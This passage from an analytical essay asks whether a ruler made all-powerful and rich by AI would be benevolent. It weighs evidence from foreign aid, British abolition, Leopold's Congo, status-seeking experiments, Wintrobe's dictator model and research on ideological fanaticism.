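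Aid fell from 0.34% of donors' national income in 2024 to 0.26% in 2025 (OECD, 2026). This saved donors only about $8 for every $10,000 of income, at a time when their economies were growing. The OECD projects that aid for malaria control could be almost 60% lower in 2026 than in 2024. This is a problem for the third premise, because aid was already cheap for donors and people still needed it. American aid is now about 0.1% of national income, a share that Bostrom and his co-authors thought would be enough only if it came from a vastly richer state.

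Norway, Sweden, Luxembourg and Denmark do much better. Each gave more than 0.7% of national income in aid in 2025, and none could hope to win a global contest for influence. Their record is good evidence that electorates can support steady giving for mostly unselfish reasons, although they are a small minority of donors.

Donor countries as a group have not given a larger share of their income as they grew richer. They gave about 0.5% in the early 1960s, and by 1990 that share had fallen by about a third, although income per person had roughly doubled. The total amount they gave still rose considerably. If a victor gave only 0.22% of world output, matching the donors' lowest share after the Cold War, he could pay everyone the $40,000 basic income once the economy was roughly 1,100 to 1,700 times its 2017 size. At 20% annual growth, that would take about 40 years.

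### Britain and the slave trade

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is the strongest example of a leading power making large sacrifices for a moral end. Britain was the leading slave-trading nation when Parliament banned the trade in 1807. British ships had carried 52% of the enslaved people transported between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar. The navy had just destroyed its main rivals at Trafalgar. Over the next sixty years, British governments bribed, pressured and sometimes attacked other countries to make them give up the slave trade too.

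Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it about 1.8% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that about 5,000 Britons died, mostly sailors who caught diseases off West Africa. They call it the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. The campaign also strained relations with France and led to a war scare with the United States in 1841.

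Only a small part of the 1.8% was government spending. Ships, courts and diplomacy cost 0.05% of national income, and compensation for slave owners, who received £20 million while the enslaved people received nothing, cost another 0.09%. Most of the rest was business that Britain gave up. The slave trade itself accounted for 0.55%, and lost exports to the West Indies for 0.54%. The lost profits from slave trading are relevant here, even though nobody had a right to them, because an unchecked victor could also take whatever he liked from other people and would have to decide not to.

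Kaufmann and Pape think the British paid these costs to reform their own country, rather than out of concern for humanity in general. The core of the antislavery movement was Protestant Dissenters, who worshipped outside the Church of England and faced legal discrimination for it. They saw slavery as one part of a corrupt system that also included the aristocracy and the established Church, and were willing to sacrifice almost anything to reform that system. Many believed God would punish England if slavery continued. They had little respect for African cultures and wanted to turn freed slaves into pious Christians and obedient workers.

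The Dissenters never had a majority, but politicians needed them. After the electoral reform of 1832, they made up about 21% of voters, while the gap between the two main parties ranged from 4% to 16% of the vote. In 1833, campaigners gave Parliament petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of eligible voters. In 1841, a government fell after proposing to remove the tariffs that kept out cheaper, slave-grown sugar. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that rulers are more likely to accept an expensive moral cause when their hold on power is weak.

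That weakens the argument, because an unchecked victor's hold on power is as strong as it can be. But there is also evidence that conviction mattered in Parliament. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study by Gwee and Tan of the votes on whether to end the naval patrols, which found that ideology was the main factor behind support for keeping them. A victor with the same beliefs might act the same way without any pressure if members voted for the patrols because they believed in them, but he might not if they were mostly afraid of losing their seats. The two explanations are hard to separate, since voters could choose members who shared their beliefs.

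British rule in Ireland at the same time was much less generous. About a million people died in the famine that began in 1845. The government spent roughly £8 million on relief, some of it as loans, and around £70 million on the Crimean War a few years later. It could have afforded more relief, but many officials believed that generous aid would make the Irish dependent and interfere with trade. A victor made rich by AI could likewise withhold help he could easily afford because he was sure it would be bad for his subjects.

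Kaufmann and Pape point out that states and charities often make cheap moral efforts, such as disaster relief, and almost never make expensive ones. This helps the argument that a victor would be kind, since abundance would make expensive efforts cheap. In an economy a thousand times larger, an effort that once cost 1.8% of national income would cost less than 0.002%.

### The Congo Free State

King Leopold II of Belgium had fewer local checks on his power than any ruler in the other cases. In 1885, the European powers and the United States recognised him as the personal sovereign of a territory more than 70 times the size of Belgium. He never visited it, the Belgian parliament had no control over it, and the people who lived there had no say in how he ruled it.

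King Leopold II of Belgium won international support for his colony, the Congo Free State, by promising to end slave trading in central Africa and to bring free trade and civilisation. At first the colony lost money, and by 1890 he had to borrow from the Belgian state. He then claimed all "vacant" land and everything that grew on it, just as bicycle and car tyres were raising the demand for rubber. Soldiers and company agents set quotas for wild rubber. They took women hostage until the men brought in enough, burned villages that resisted, and cut off hands to prove that they had not wasted bullets.

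Nobody took a census, so estimates of the deaths vary widely. In *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998), Adam Hochschild cites historians who think the population fell by about half, or some 10 million people, through killing, hunger, disease and a collapse in births. Other historians think this is far too high. Hochschild also cites an estimate that Leopold made about $1.1 billion in 1990s dollars from the colony.

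This is the case where abundance would most plausibly have prevented the cruelty. Leopold's agents mutilated people to get rubber. If he could have made it in an automated factory, he would have had no reason to force anyone into the forest. Nazi Germany, by contrast, murdered people even when this harmed its war effort. Alexander could fairly say that much historical oppression was like Leopold's, in that rulers wanted labour, land or taxes and hurt people to get them.

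Rubber from Asian plantations became plentiful and cheap around 1910–13, and forced rubber collection in the Congo ended at about the same time. But Belgium had taken over the colony in 1908 and was also introducing reforms, so cheap rubber may not have been the cause. Forced labour also continued in other forms, as the colonial government made villagers grow cotton and other crops and recruiters forced men into the mines. An abundance of one product did not free people whose labour was still useful for something else. A victor with robots wouldn't need anyone's labour, so he would not have this motive.

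Leopold did not become gentler as he grew richer. He spent the money on palaces, monuments and a young mistress, and the quotas continued. He seems to have been close to the ruler who always wants another shrine. With enough robots, he could have built his monuments without any Congolese workers, but the robots would not have given him a reason to feed the people he no longer needed. His promises to end slave trading also show the danger of judging a future victor by what he says while he still needs other countries' approval.

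Outsiders eventually stopped King Leopold II. E. D. Morel, a shipping clerk, noticed that ships arrived from the Congo full of rubber and ivory and went back carrying mostly soldiers, guns and ammunition. He concluded that nobody was paying the workers. His campaign, a damning report by the British consul Roger Casement, and pressure from Britain and the United States pushed Belgium into taking the colony from Leopold.

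### Does generosity need a rival?

The Marshall Plan began at the start of the Cold War, and aid fell by a third soon after the Cold War ended. Powerful states may be generous partly because they are competing for allies. An unchecked victor would have no one to compete with, so he might give less than the United States did in 1948.

The best reply is that rivals also discourage generosity. Kaufmann and Pape argue that a state that spends money on a moral cause becomes weaker compared with its competitors, which gives even well-meaning people a reason to refuse. Some British conservatives thought slavery was wrong but opposed abolition for this reason. Rivalry has also led states to do a lot of harm. During the Cold War, the United States helped to overthrow elected governments in Iran and Guatemala because it feared Soviet influence. A victor would not need such coups and could spend on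 his subjects what states now spend on defending themselves from each other.

This reply is convincing about the harm but less so about the money. Losing its rival let the United States cut military spending from about 5% of national output in 1990 to about 3% in 2000. That saved about ten times the entire foreign aid budget, yet foreign aid fell by half as a share of national income.

Still, donors kept giving more than 0.2% of their income when they had no serious rival, and some of that was surely goodwill. More discouragingly, the rulers in these cases used their power well under pressure from others. American presidents needed votes in Congress, British governments needed the Dissenters' support, and Leopold gave up the Congo only under pressure from abroad. An unchecked victor would face no such pressure, so his subjects would have to hope that he already wanted to help them.

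## Status and the wish to stand above others

The argument's fourth premise is that the victor wants nothing that requires others to have less or to be unfree. The wish for status seems to contradict this, because a ruler who wants to stand above other people needs them to be below him, however rich everyone becomes. How much this would hurt them depends on what he wants to be ahead in.

### Goods that growth can't multiply

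The economist Fred Hirsch gave the best-known account of this problem in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). A *positional good* is one whose value depends on how much of it a person has compared with others. Routledge, the book's publisher, gives a Rembrandt painting and an elite private education as examples, and contrasts them with flushing toilets and good food. A toilet works just as well when all the neighbours have one, but an elite education is worth less if everybody has it, because part of its purpose is to get its graduates ahead of other applicants.

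In the chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, Hirsch argues that no amount of growth can satisfy people's desires for distinction, exclusive access and leadership positions. Rank is the purest case, since one person can move up only if someone else moves down. A reference entry on the *positional economy* gives the example that higher productivity doesn't let everyone become a company president.

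Growth doesn't help with things in fixed supply either. Suppose 100,000 families want to live on a bay that has room for 1,000 houses, and the richest 1,000 outbid the rest. If every family's income rises tenfold, the bids rise tenfold too, and the same 1,000 families live on the bay.

John Maynard Keynes had drawn a similar distinction in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). People feel absolute needs whatever their neighbours have, but they feel relative needs only if meeting them "lifts us above" other people. Keynes predicted that living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times higher within a century. He thought absolute needs might then be close to satisfied, provided there were no major wars and no great rise in population. But relative needs, he wrote, "may indeed be insatiable", because they rise with the general level of wealth.

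This is a problem for the optimistic argument because, as Moorhouse and MacAskill pointed out, a very rich person tends to spend money on whichever want is satisfied most slowly. If Keynes is right, superiority over others could be most of what a victor still wants.

Keynes was hopeful, expecting people to see the love of money as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity" once society no longer needed anyone to accumulate wealth. Some would still pursue it, but others would no longer have to applaud them, unless an unchecked victor forced them to.

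### How many people would rather be ahead?

In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 staff and students at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one, they would earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the first world, accepting half the income to be ahead of others.

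A larger and more representative survey found less of this. Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, asked 1,552 people in Germany whether they would rather have €3,000 a month while others had €2,000, or €4,000 while others had €6,000. Only 32.8% chose to be ahead, although it would have cost them just a quarter of their income. For leisure, the figure was 25.3%. Their child's IQ was the only item on which more people chose the relative advantage than the absolute one. People who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to want to be ahead, which suggests that the question measures concern for status.

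Respondents in both surveys had to give up something to come first, but a victor can have both the highest income and the biggest lead. Some people who wouldn't sacrifice anything to be ahead might still enjoy it if it required no sacrifice, so these figures could understate how many potential rulers would like their subjects to have less. But the questions don't draw attention to how the choice affects other people. Anyone who picked the first Harvard world was choosing for everyone else to earn $175,000 less, and they might have hesitated if they had been taking that money from real people.

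### Paying to destroy other people's money

In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) put players in groups of four, with screens between them, and let them win real money by betting. Two of the four received extra money throughout, only because their surnames came first in the alphabet, and everyone knew this. The favoured players finished the betting with about £11 on average and the others with about £6. Each player could then pay to destroy, or "burn", the others' money, at a price between 2p and 25p for each pound burned, though nobody could make money by doing so.

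In the main sessions, 62.5% of the players burned money, and the average player lost 48.7% of their earnings this way. The richest lost the most. Players burned less when the price was 25p than when it was lower, but about as many of them burned some.

Much of this was the poor resenting the rich. Players who had received no gifts especially targeted money that others had been given, so they seem to have cared about fairness as well as rank. The favoured players, whose position was closer to a victor's, also burned others' money, but partly because they expected the others to burn theirs. One explained afterwards that the other players were going to "fry" the winner, so the winner had burned their money first.

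An unchecked victor has no reason to fear what others might do to him, so experiments that remove this fear are more relevant. In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo carried out only one randomly chosen player's decision, so anyone whose choice counted was safe from the others. Almost half of the players still burned money, and they destroyed about 23% of the others' earnings.

Other researchers have also removed the unfair gifts. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews games in which players start with equal prospects and gain nothing by destroying each other's money. When only one of the two players could destroy money, the destruction rate was 0%, 4%, 11% and 15.5% in four studies. In the study with the 0% rate, it rose to 77.8% when both players could, and the researchers attributed most of that increase to fear.

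So most people who hold all the power and have no grievance leave the other person alone. The minority who don't may enjoy doing harm, which is more personal cruelty than a wish for status. People also do more harm when they can hide it. In the original version of the game, players destroyed money 8.5% of the time when the victim would know who had done it, and nearly 40% of the time when the loss could have been bad luck. A ruler whose machines carry out his orders might find it easy to hide what he does.

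Experiments disagree on whether being ahead makes people kinder to those behind them. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants. People took about 30% of their opportunities to destroy someone's income, and did so less often when the experimenters had given them an arbitrary advantage. But in *Reference Point Effects in Antisocial Preferences*, Abbink, Masclet and van Veelen found that people burned more of others' money when they were ahead than when they were behind. The pattern reversed when the same choice was about creating money instead of destroying it. Dickinson, who compared money burning with people's answers to moral dilemmas, also found that some players burned money to widen a lead they already had. A victor with that preference would have a reason to keep his subjects poor even though their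 wealth could never threaten him.

### What a ruler who wants status might actually want

"Status" can mean having more than other people, being admired by them, or having power over them. A ruler could want one of these without the others, and the consequences for his subjects would be very different depending on which he wanted.

| What he wants | Must others be poor? | Must others be unfree? |
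|---|---|---|
| To be the richest | No, only poorer than he is | Only if they might overtake him |
| The biggest possible lead in wealth | The poorer they are, the better for him | They must not be free to get much richer |
| Sincere admiration | No | No, and it may be worth more if they are free |
| Public praise, sincere or not | No | Yes, critics must keep quiet |
| Power over people | No, but need makes them easier to command | Yes, at least the people he commands |

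A ruler who only wants to be the richest can still be generous. The ruler described earlier, with $1 million trillion a year, could pay for everyone's basic income and still come first. Even if he gave each of his 8 billion subjects $124 million a year, he would give away more than 99% of his income and still keep about $8,000 trillion, roughly 65 million times as much as anyone else.

But he has no reason to make the gift either, because he comes first with or without it, so he needs a trace of goodwill, as the third premise says. He might also worry about the distant future. If one subject's income grew by 5% a year while his stayed the same, she would overtake him in about 370 years, which matters to someone who expects to live for a thousand. He could prevent this by capping everyone's income at half of his own, which few people would call oppression.

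Rank in anything other than wealth is harder to protect. If the same ruler also wants to be the best singer alive, thousands of his subjects are probably better, and he has to either accept this or stop them from singing. The Roman emperor Nero competed in the Olympic Games in AD 67 and fell out of his chariot, but the judges gave him the prize anyway. According to the Roman biographer Suetonius, he also had the statues of earlier champions pulled down. On the same tour, Nero declared the Greeks free and exempted them from tax, apparently because he was so pleased with their applause. (A later emperor, Vespasian, soon took both gifts back.)

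A ruler who wants sincere admiration has a reason to leave people free, because praise means more when it comes from someone who could have refused it. Hegel made a related point in 1807 about a master who wants recognition but can get it only from a slave he doesn't respect. However, plenty of dictators have seemed content with forced praise. AI might let a ruler have sincere admiration without leaving people free. If personal AI agents can shape most of a person's opinions, as Amodei expects, the ruler could use them to teach everyone to love him.

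Abundance does least to satisfy the desire for power over others, as Drexler conceded. A victor has power over someone if he can make her do what she would otherwise refuse to do, so he would lose it by making her fully independent. She need not be poor, since a comfortable income that he can cut off at any time might make her just as obedient. The damage could be limited if he only wants a few hundred courtiers to order around, because he could probably find volunteers and leave everyone else alone. But if he wants to command everybody, or people who would rather not obey, he can't do it without making them unfree.

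A victorious party or nation could be worse than a single ruler in this respect, because millions of its members might want someone beneath them. W. E. B. Du Bois described something like this in *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935). White workers in the American South after the Civil War earned little but also received "a sort of public and psychological wage." Officials treated them with courtesy, and they could use parks and schools closed to Black people. Doubling everyone's income would not have increased this psychological wage, because it depended on excluding somebody.

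Growing wealth can even lead those at the top to take away freedoms. After the Black Death raised wages in England, Parliament passed a law in 1363 that restricted what ploughmen, craftsmen and merchants could wear, because ordinary people had begun to dress like their social superiors. Parliament repealed the law within two years. Cameras everywhere would make it easy to enforce such laws, which was hard to do in the fourteenth century.

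### Separate ladders and public baths

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler answers that great inequality of wealth becomes compatible with high living standards for everyone. Giving each subject $1 million a year would take 0.8% of the income of the ruler in the example and leave him about a trillion times richer than each of them. That should satisfy a ruler who wants to be far richer than his subjects, but not one who always wants to widen the gap.

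People can also compete in many separate rankings. If 8 billion people all care about the same ranking, only one can be first, but if they split into 80 million groups of 100, each with its own game or craft, 80 million people can be first at something. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people would feel less envy in a society with many different things to be good at and no agreement about which matter most. Hirsch is right that growth can't create more first places in a given ranking, but free people with spare time can keep inventing new things to compete at.

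This reply is convincing about the subjects, who could live very happily without ever outranking the victor, but less convincing about the victor himself. He has to let people admire champions and saints he has nothing to do with, and a jealous ruler may not allow that.

The most encouraging reply is that giving can bring status. In Greek and Roman cities, rich people paid for baths, theatres, festivals and cheap grain, and the cities thanked them with statues, inscriptions and front-row seats. In the second century, a rich man called Opramoas gave money to about thirty cities in what is now south-west Turkey, much of it after an earthquake. His tomb is covered in official letters and decrees praising him. A victor who wanted the whole world's admiration might be extremely generous.

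The ancient benefactors had rivals, though, and cities could refuse to honour them. Crowds sometimes shouted at rich men until they promised a gift, and the law required some of the spending. The gifts also reflected the social order. When a benefactor handed out money, town councillors often received more than ordinary citizens, and slaves usually received nothing.

Augustus, the first Roman emperor, is a closer parallel to such a victor. He boasted of several cash gifts that each went to at least 250,000 people in the city of Rome, and he kept giving after he had defeated all of his rivals. But after 19 BC, he let only members of the imperial family celebrate triumphs, the processions that had been the greatest honour a Roman general could win. His example suggests that a ruler who loves glory may be much more willing to share money than honours.

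### Do status contests grow as scarcity recedes?

David Althaus, who co-wrote the paper on malevolent leaders, suggested in an online discussion that as scarcity declines, "zero-sum status games could become more prevalent". He was less sure that this already explains the bitterness of politics in the United States, which he thought might be due more to inequality and weak safety nets. Hirsch had similarly predicted, as his son explains in CUSP's *Why do we still worship at the altar of economic growth?*, that once a country can provide food, clothing and shelter, further growth is increasingly about positional goods.

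Some survey evidence supports this. When researchers asked the Harvard question in another survey, 33% chose to be ahead at the original incomes, and 48% when all the incomes were four times higher. Behringer and colleagues also found that people who were satisfied with their income were somewhat more likely to choose a relative advantage, at least after allowing for their other attitudes. Perhaps people care more about rank when they have enough of everything else.

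But people seem to be nastier to each other when resources are scarce. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment in which herders in southern Namibia could pay to destroy a stranger's money. In areas with poor grazing, 40% did so, compared with 23.3% in similar areas with better grazing. Syrian refugees were also more destructive in parts of a camp with fewer facilities.

*Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* (Sahil Chinoy, Nathan Nunn, Sandra Sequeira and Stefanie Stantcheva, 2023) reports a survey of about 20,400 US residents on whether one group's gains, such as those of immigrants or the rich, come at the expense of others. People whose families had moved up in the world were less likely to think so. Data from many countries showed the same for people who had grown up during faster economic growth. This counts against Althaus's suggestion, since abundance would presumably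 arrive through very fast growth.

Both sides could be right, because believing that life is zero-sum is different from wanting to come first. Someone who grows up in a boom may stop thinking that immigrants make him poorer and still want a bigger house than his brother's. In that case, abundance would reduce fights over jobs and land, which are the more dangerous kind, but people would spend more of their time competing for rank.

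The study's results also depend on people's experience of getting richer, not on how rich they are. Growth can't stay that fast forever, and under an unchecked victor who owns nearly everything, nobody else could rise far. His subjects' grandchildren might be born into great wealth and never see anyone's position improve unless somebody else fell out of favour.

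## Ideological zeal and the wish to govern how others live

A ruler can be rich, safe and indifferent to rank and still want everyone to pray the way he does. Alexander conceded that some ideologues would not be kind victors. The wish to govern how others live makes the fourth premise false, and growing richer may only make that wish easier to act on.

### When other people's freedom is the cost

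In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern what someone enjoys himself, from *external preferences*, which concern what other people receive or how they live. A man who wants the town to build a swimming pool because he likes swimming has a personal preference. If he never swims and wants the pool because he admires athletes, his preference is external. Dworkin thought governments should ignore external preferences when they add up what people want, because otherwise a person's share depends on how much his neighbours approve of him.

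External preferences can be kind, like the goodwill in the third premise, which is a wish about what others receive. They threaten freedom when a ruler wants people to live in a way they would not choose.

In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen showed how much trouble people can cause by wanting to govern how others live. His example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude thinks the book is filthy. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but he would get even more enjoyment from making Prude read it.

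| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose society lets each man decide whether to read the book himself. Prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so he leaves it alone. Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, so he reads it. But both men would rather that Prude read it than Lewd. Sen concluded that no rule can always respect even this much personal freedom and also always choose what everybody prefers.

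One way out is a bargain in which Prude reads the book and Lewd doesn't. Sen was doubtful, partly because somebody would have to check that Prude was reading it. If Prude is an unchecked victor, he needs no bargain, because he can burn the book and get his first choice.

Prude objects to Lewd's freedom itself, and getting richer does not make him object less. Suppose he rules the world with logarithmic utility, and his utility falls by 0.01 in any year when his subjects read what they like. That is as bad for him as losing 1% of his wealth, however much he has. Suppose also that enforcing a ban costs $1 trillion a year. If he controls $10 trillion a year, paying for the ban lowers his utility by about 0.11, so he lets them read. Once he controls more than about $100 trillion, he prefers the ban. At $6,000 trillion, paying for it lowers his utility by less than 0.0002.

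Like Prude, the planner who cared slightly about animals imposed an external preference once she was rich enough, in her case by eventually banning factory farming. Many people would welcome her ban and hate Prude's, but abundance lets a ruler act on slight intolerance as easily as on slight goodwill.

Greater wealth also makes Prude harder to bribe. To make up for the 0.01, his subjects would have to raise his wealth by 1%, which is $100 billion a year when he has $10 trillion and $60 trillion a year when he has $6,000 trillion. Since he could take the money anyway, they have nothing to offer him.

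Distance might help if a ruler only dislikes seeing people read a forbidden book, since they could read it near another star. But many people object to cruelty in countries they will never visit, and a zealot can feel the same way about blasphemy. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (David Althaus and co-authors, 2026) calls such preferences "fussy" because they rule out most of the ways the world could be. For example, one strict religious study group in Saudi Arabia in the 1990s banned *The Smurfs*.

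### Two dictators and one economic boom

*The Tinpot and the Totalitarian* (Wintrobe 1990) models the two types of dictator mentioned earlier to explain why they respond differently to the same economic news. The tinpot wants the comforts of office, such as palaces, Mercedes-Benzes and Swiss bank accounts, while the totalitarian wants power itself.

In the model, power comes from loyalty and repression, and repression also affects loyalty. A little repression raises loyalty because it makes opposition dangerous, but a lot lowers it because it leaves people so badly off. A tinpot uses just enough repression to reach the power he needs. A totalitarian keeps adding repression after it has begun to reduce loyalty, and stops only when the lost loyalty would reduce his power more than the extra repression would increase it.

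When the economy improves, people become more loyal at any given level of repression. The tinpot dictator then has more power than he needs, so he can ease repression, while the totalitarian uses the added loyalty to repress more.

A simplified version with invented formulas shows how the two dictators' levels of repression diverge as the economy improves. Let *R* be repression, *L* = *A* + 2*R* − *R*² be loyalty, and *L* × *R* be power. A better economy means a higher *A*. The tinpot needs 5 units of power, while the totalitarian chooses the *R* that gives him the most power.

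| Economy | Tinpot's repression | Tinpot's power | Totalitarian's repression | Totalitarian's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor (*A* = 4) | 1.0 | 5 | 2.0 | 8 |
| Better (*A* = 15) | 0.32 | 5 | 3.0 | 36 |
| Extremely rich (*A* = 500) | 0.01 | 5 | 13.6 | about 4,650 |

The pattern reverses in a slump, when a tinpot should increase repression. *Purge to succeed*, a Times Higher Education review of Wintrobe's later book, cites the Shah of Iran as a tinpot who mistakenly eased repression instead. Most dictators fall somewhere between the two types. According to The Independent Review (1999), the ruler in Wintrobe's general model cares about both power and personal consumption, and the two types are the extremes.

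Alexander's kind victor is what Wintrobe calls a tinpot, but with a very good economy. Robot soldiers would help a tinpot's subjects further, because they would give him all the power he needs without any police. But they could be terrible for a totalitarian's subjects, because in Wintrobe's model only the loss of loyalty limits his repression, and a ruler whose machines always obey doesn't need loyalty. This goes beyond the model, since Wintrobe's dictators needed people, but it follows from his reasoning.

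The theory fits history unevenly. In the 1950s, Stalin's successors released most of the prisoners in the Soviet labour camps while the economy was growing quickly, the opposite of what the theory predicts for totalitarian rulers. The new leaders may have been less totalitarian than Stalin, but reclassifying rulers after the fact makes the theory hard to test. A later model by Bart Capéau and a co-author, in which a dictator lives off a single export crop, also divides power-maximising rulers into benevolent, tyrannical and totalitarian ones. This suggests that love of power does not always lead rulers to repress more in good times.

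A believer also differs from someone who loves power for its own sake because he might relax once everyone lives as he thinks they should. But his subjects would be safe from the police only as long as none of them wanted to live differently.

### Fanaticism and the worst atrocities

Althaus and co-authors define *ideological fanaticism* as a combination of three traits. A fanatic is absolutely certain about both facts and morals, divides humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means to win. Someone who lacks one of these traits is much less dangerous. A Nazi who thought his racial theories were only probably true might change his mind, and one who refused to use violence might still hate people but wouldn't kill them. Strong convictions alone don't make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King Jr. had radical aims for his time, but he stayed open to evidence and opposed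 violence.

The study counts 116 episodes of mass killing since 1800 in which more than 100,000 people died. The ten worst account for 181 million of the 266 million deaths. Althaus and his co-authors judge that fanaticism was among the handful of most important causes of eight of the ten, including the Taiping Rebellion in China and the killings under Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Of the other two, they attribute the deaths in Leopold's Congo mainly to greed and the First World War mainly to rivalry between great powers.

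The researchers did the coding themselves and say they are not historians. They split the Second World War into three entries, which raises the number of fanatical cases. They argue that counting it once would not change the main finding, because that war, the Taiping Rebellion and the killings under Stalin and Mao together account for over 100 million deaths. Adjusting for world population would probably add the Napoleonic Wars and reduce the eight cases to seven.

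A second objection is that the list covers only deliberate killing. It omits the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed around 30 million people, and the famines in British India, which killed nearly as many. Anyone who starts with deliberate killing will find killers with strong motives, but people also kill deliberately for land, money and power, so the count could have come out differently. The researchers chose deliberate deaths because they expect technology to prevent most accidental ones, leaving mainly the harm that powerful people intend. That makes the list more relevant to an unchecked victor, who could end famines if he wanted to.

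Starting in 1800 also leaves out the Mongol conquests and most of the Atlantic slave trade. In the online discussion that followed, a critic argued that the Mongols wanted an empire and didn't consider their enemies evil, and that wars blamed on ideology might have happened without it. On this view, the main danger is that some people have far more power than others. The authors' side replied that conquerors without an ideology have no reason to make anyone suffer forever and are more open to compromise.

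The early Mongol Empire supports the optimistic argument because it let its subjects keep their religions. A conqueror with nothing left to conquer might do the same, but his tolerance would not help the people he had killed on the way.

The label "fanatical" can also be applied very broadly. In 1965–66, the Indonesian army and its allies killed between 500,000 and 1 million people in a purge of communists, with encouragement from Western governments. If fierce anti-communism counts as fanaticism, officials of liberal democracies can be fanatics too, and the label becomes less useful for predicting which victors would be dangerous.

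The list's biggest gap here is that it includes no killings in a world of abundance, so it cannot show how much effect zeal would have without scarcity. Althaus and co-authors think that economic and political chaos makes fanatical ideas more attractive and that technological progress could remove much of the despair behind them. A rich world might therefore produce fewer fanatics in future generations, but this is little evidence about a victor who formed his beliefs before the boom.

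### Who would build a hell?

The same study also included questions about punishment. It surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and kept 1,084 after removing people who failed attention checks, admitted to dishonest answers or gave badly inconsistent ones. One item was the statement that if hell did not exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". Respondents were also asked whether the world should have such a system and whether they would create one themselves.

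The researchers counted only people who agreed with the statement, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and thought at least 1% of humanity deserved such pain forever.

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if there isn't one | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system of unbearable, endless pain for the deserving | 8–11% | 19–24% |
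| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

The last row is the most relevant to a victor, because it asks what the respondent would do.

These figures are shaky. The respondents came from online panels, which do not represent their countries. In one of the American samples, 39% were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% in another. People who rush through surveys for money may read the question as asking whether they dislike evil. The Pakistani data are the weakest. Only 13% of respondents there passed the checks, and of those, 51% agreed with creating hell, but only about 11% answered all three questions consistently.

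Althaus and co-authors acknowledge these problems and report that a stricter sample of 748 people gave similar, though somewhat milder, results. They also argue that the gap between answering a survey and acting on the answer could shrink, because a ruler whose AI asks what he wants and then does it never has to watch anyone suffer.

The true share of people who would build a hell could be far below the survey's figures, since a victor would still have many chances to reconsider and most people would probably recoil from a real torture chamber. Even a much smaller share could matter. Suppose 1 possible victor in 100 would build a hell, and the other 99 would each produce a world worth 0.95 on the scale where extinction is 0. The average world would be worth about 0.90 if the hell scores −4, but about −0.06, which is worse than extinction, if it scores −100.

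Alexander's exception for sadists might not cover these people. Wanting to create hell correlated only weakly with sadism (0.25). Its correlations with items about fanaticism, such as believing that some sources are always correct, were similar or slightly higher. Many respondents may want the punishment because they think it is just, and becoming rich would give them no reason to stop wanting it.

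### Would plenty have stopped the Nazis?

Nazi Germany is the hardest case to settle, because its leaders talked constantly about both scarcity and race. Abundance might have prevented much of the killing if they killed because they believed there was too little land and food, but if they killed because they thought Jews were evil, it would have given them more means to do so, such as trains for deportations.

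The historian Timothy Snyder emphasizes land and food in *Black Earth* (2015). He argues that Hitler saw history as a struggle between races for limited soil. A British blockade had left Germans hungry in the First World War, and Hitler wanted Ukraine's fertile land so that nobody could starve Germany again. In 1941, German officials planned to seize Soviet grain and expected tens of millions of people to starve. The army let around 3 million Soviet prisoners of war die, many from hunger.

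Other historians put ideology first. Saul Friedländer, in *Nazi Germany and the Jews* (1997), describes a "redemptive" antisemitism, the belief that Germany could be saved only by getting rid of the Jews. The later killings fit this account well. In November 1943, the SS shot about 42,000 Jewish prisoners in the Lublin district of occupied Poland, although many of them were working for the German war effort. The Jews on the island of Rhodes occupied no farmland that Germany needed, but in July 1944, with the Soviet army advancing, the Germans sent more than 1,600 of them by ship and train to Auschwitz.

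The accounts overlap. Snyder also thinks that Hitler blamed Jews for spreading ideas, such as universal ethics, that stopped races from fighting, which Hitler saw as their natural state. Christian Gerlach, who has studied German food policy, argues that food shortages in 1942 led officials to speed up the murder of Jews in occupied Poland, so hunger can affect when a massacre happens even when hatred is the reason for it.

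Abundance would have made the most difference if Germany's main motive was fear of hunger. Germany would not have needed a plan to starve Soviet cities, and might not have invaded at all. But in Snyder's account, Hitler rejected the idea that science could feed Germany from its own soil. After the war, West Germans lived on much less land and took in millions of refugees, yet within about ten years they were richer than Germans had ever been. The belief in a land shortage was largely false, and Hitler held on to it against people who knew better, though an actual boom would have been harder for him to dismiss than a forecast of one.

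Hitler also measured German living standards against those of Americans, so enough food for everyone would not have satisfied him. Some Nazis valued farming for itself. Heinrich Himmler's staff drew up plans to remove tens of millions of Slavs from eastern Europe after a German victory and settle German farmers in their place. Himmler wanted a race of soldier-farmers, which a factory producing unlimited grain would not have given him.

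These plans are the closest thing to a statement of what the Nazis would have done as secure victors, and they are strong evidence that safety would not have made them kinder.

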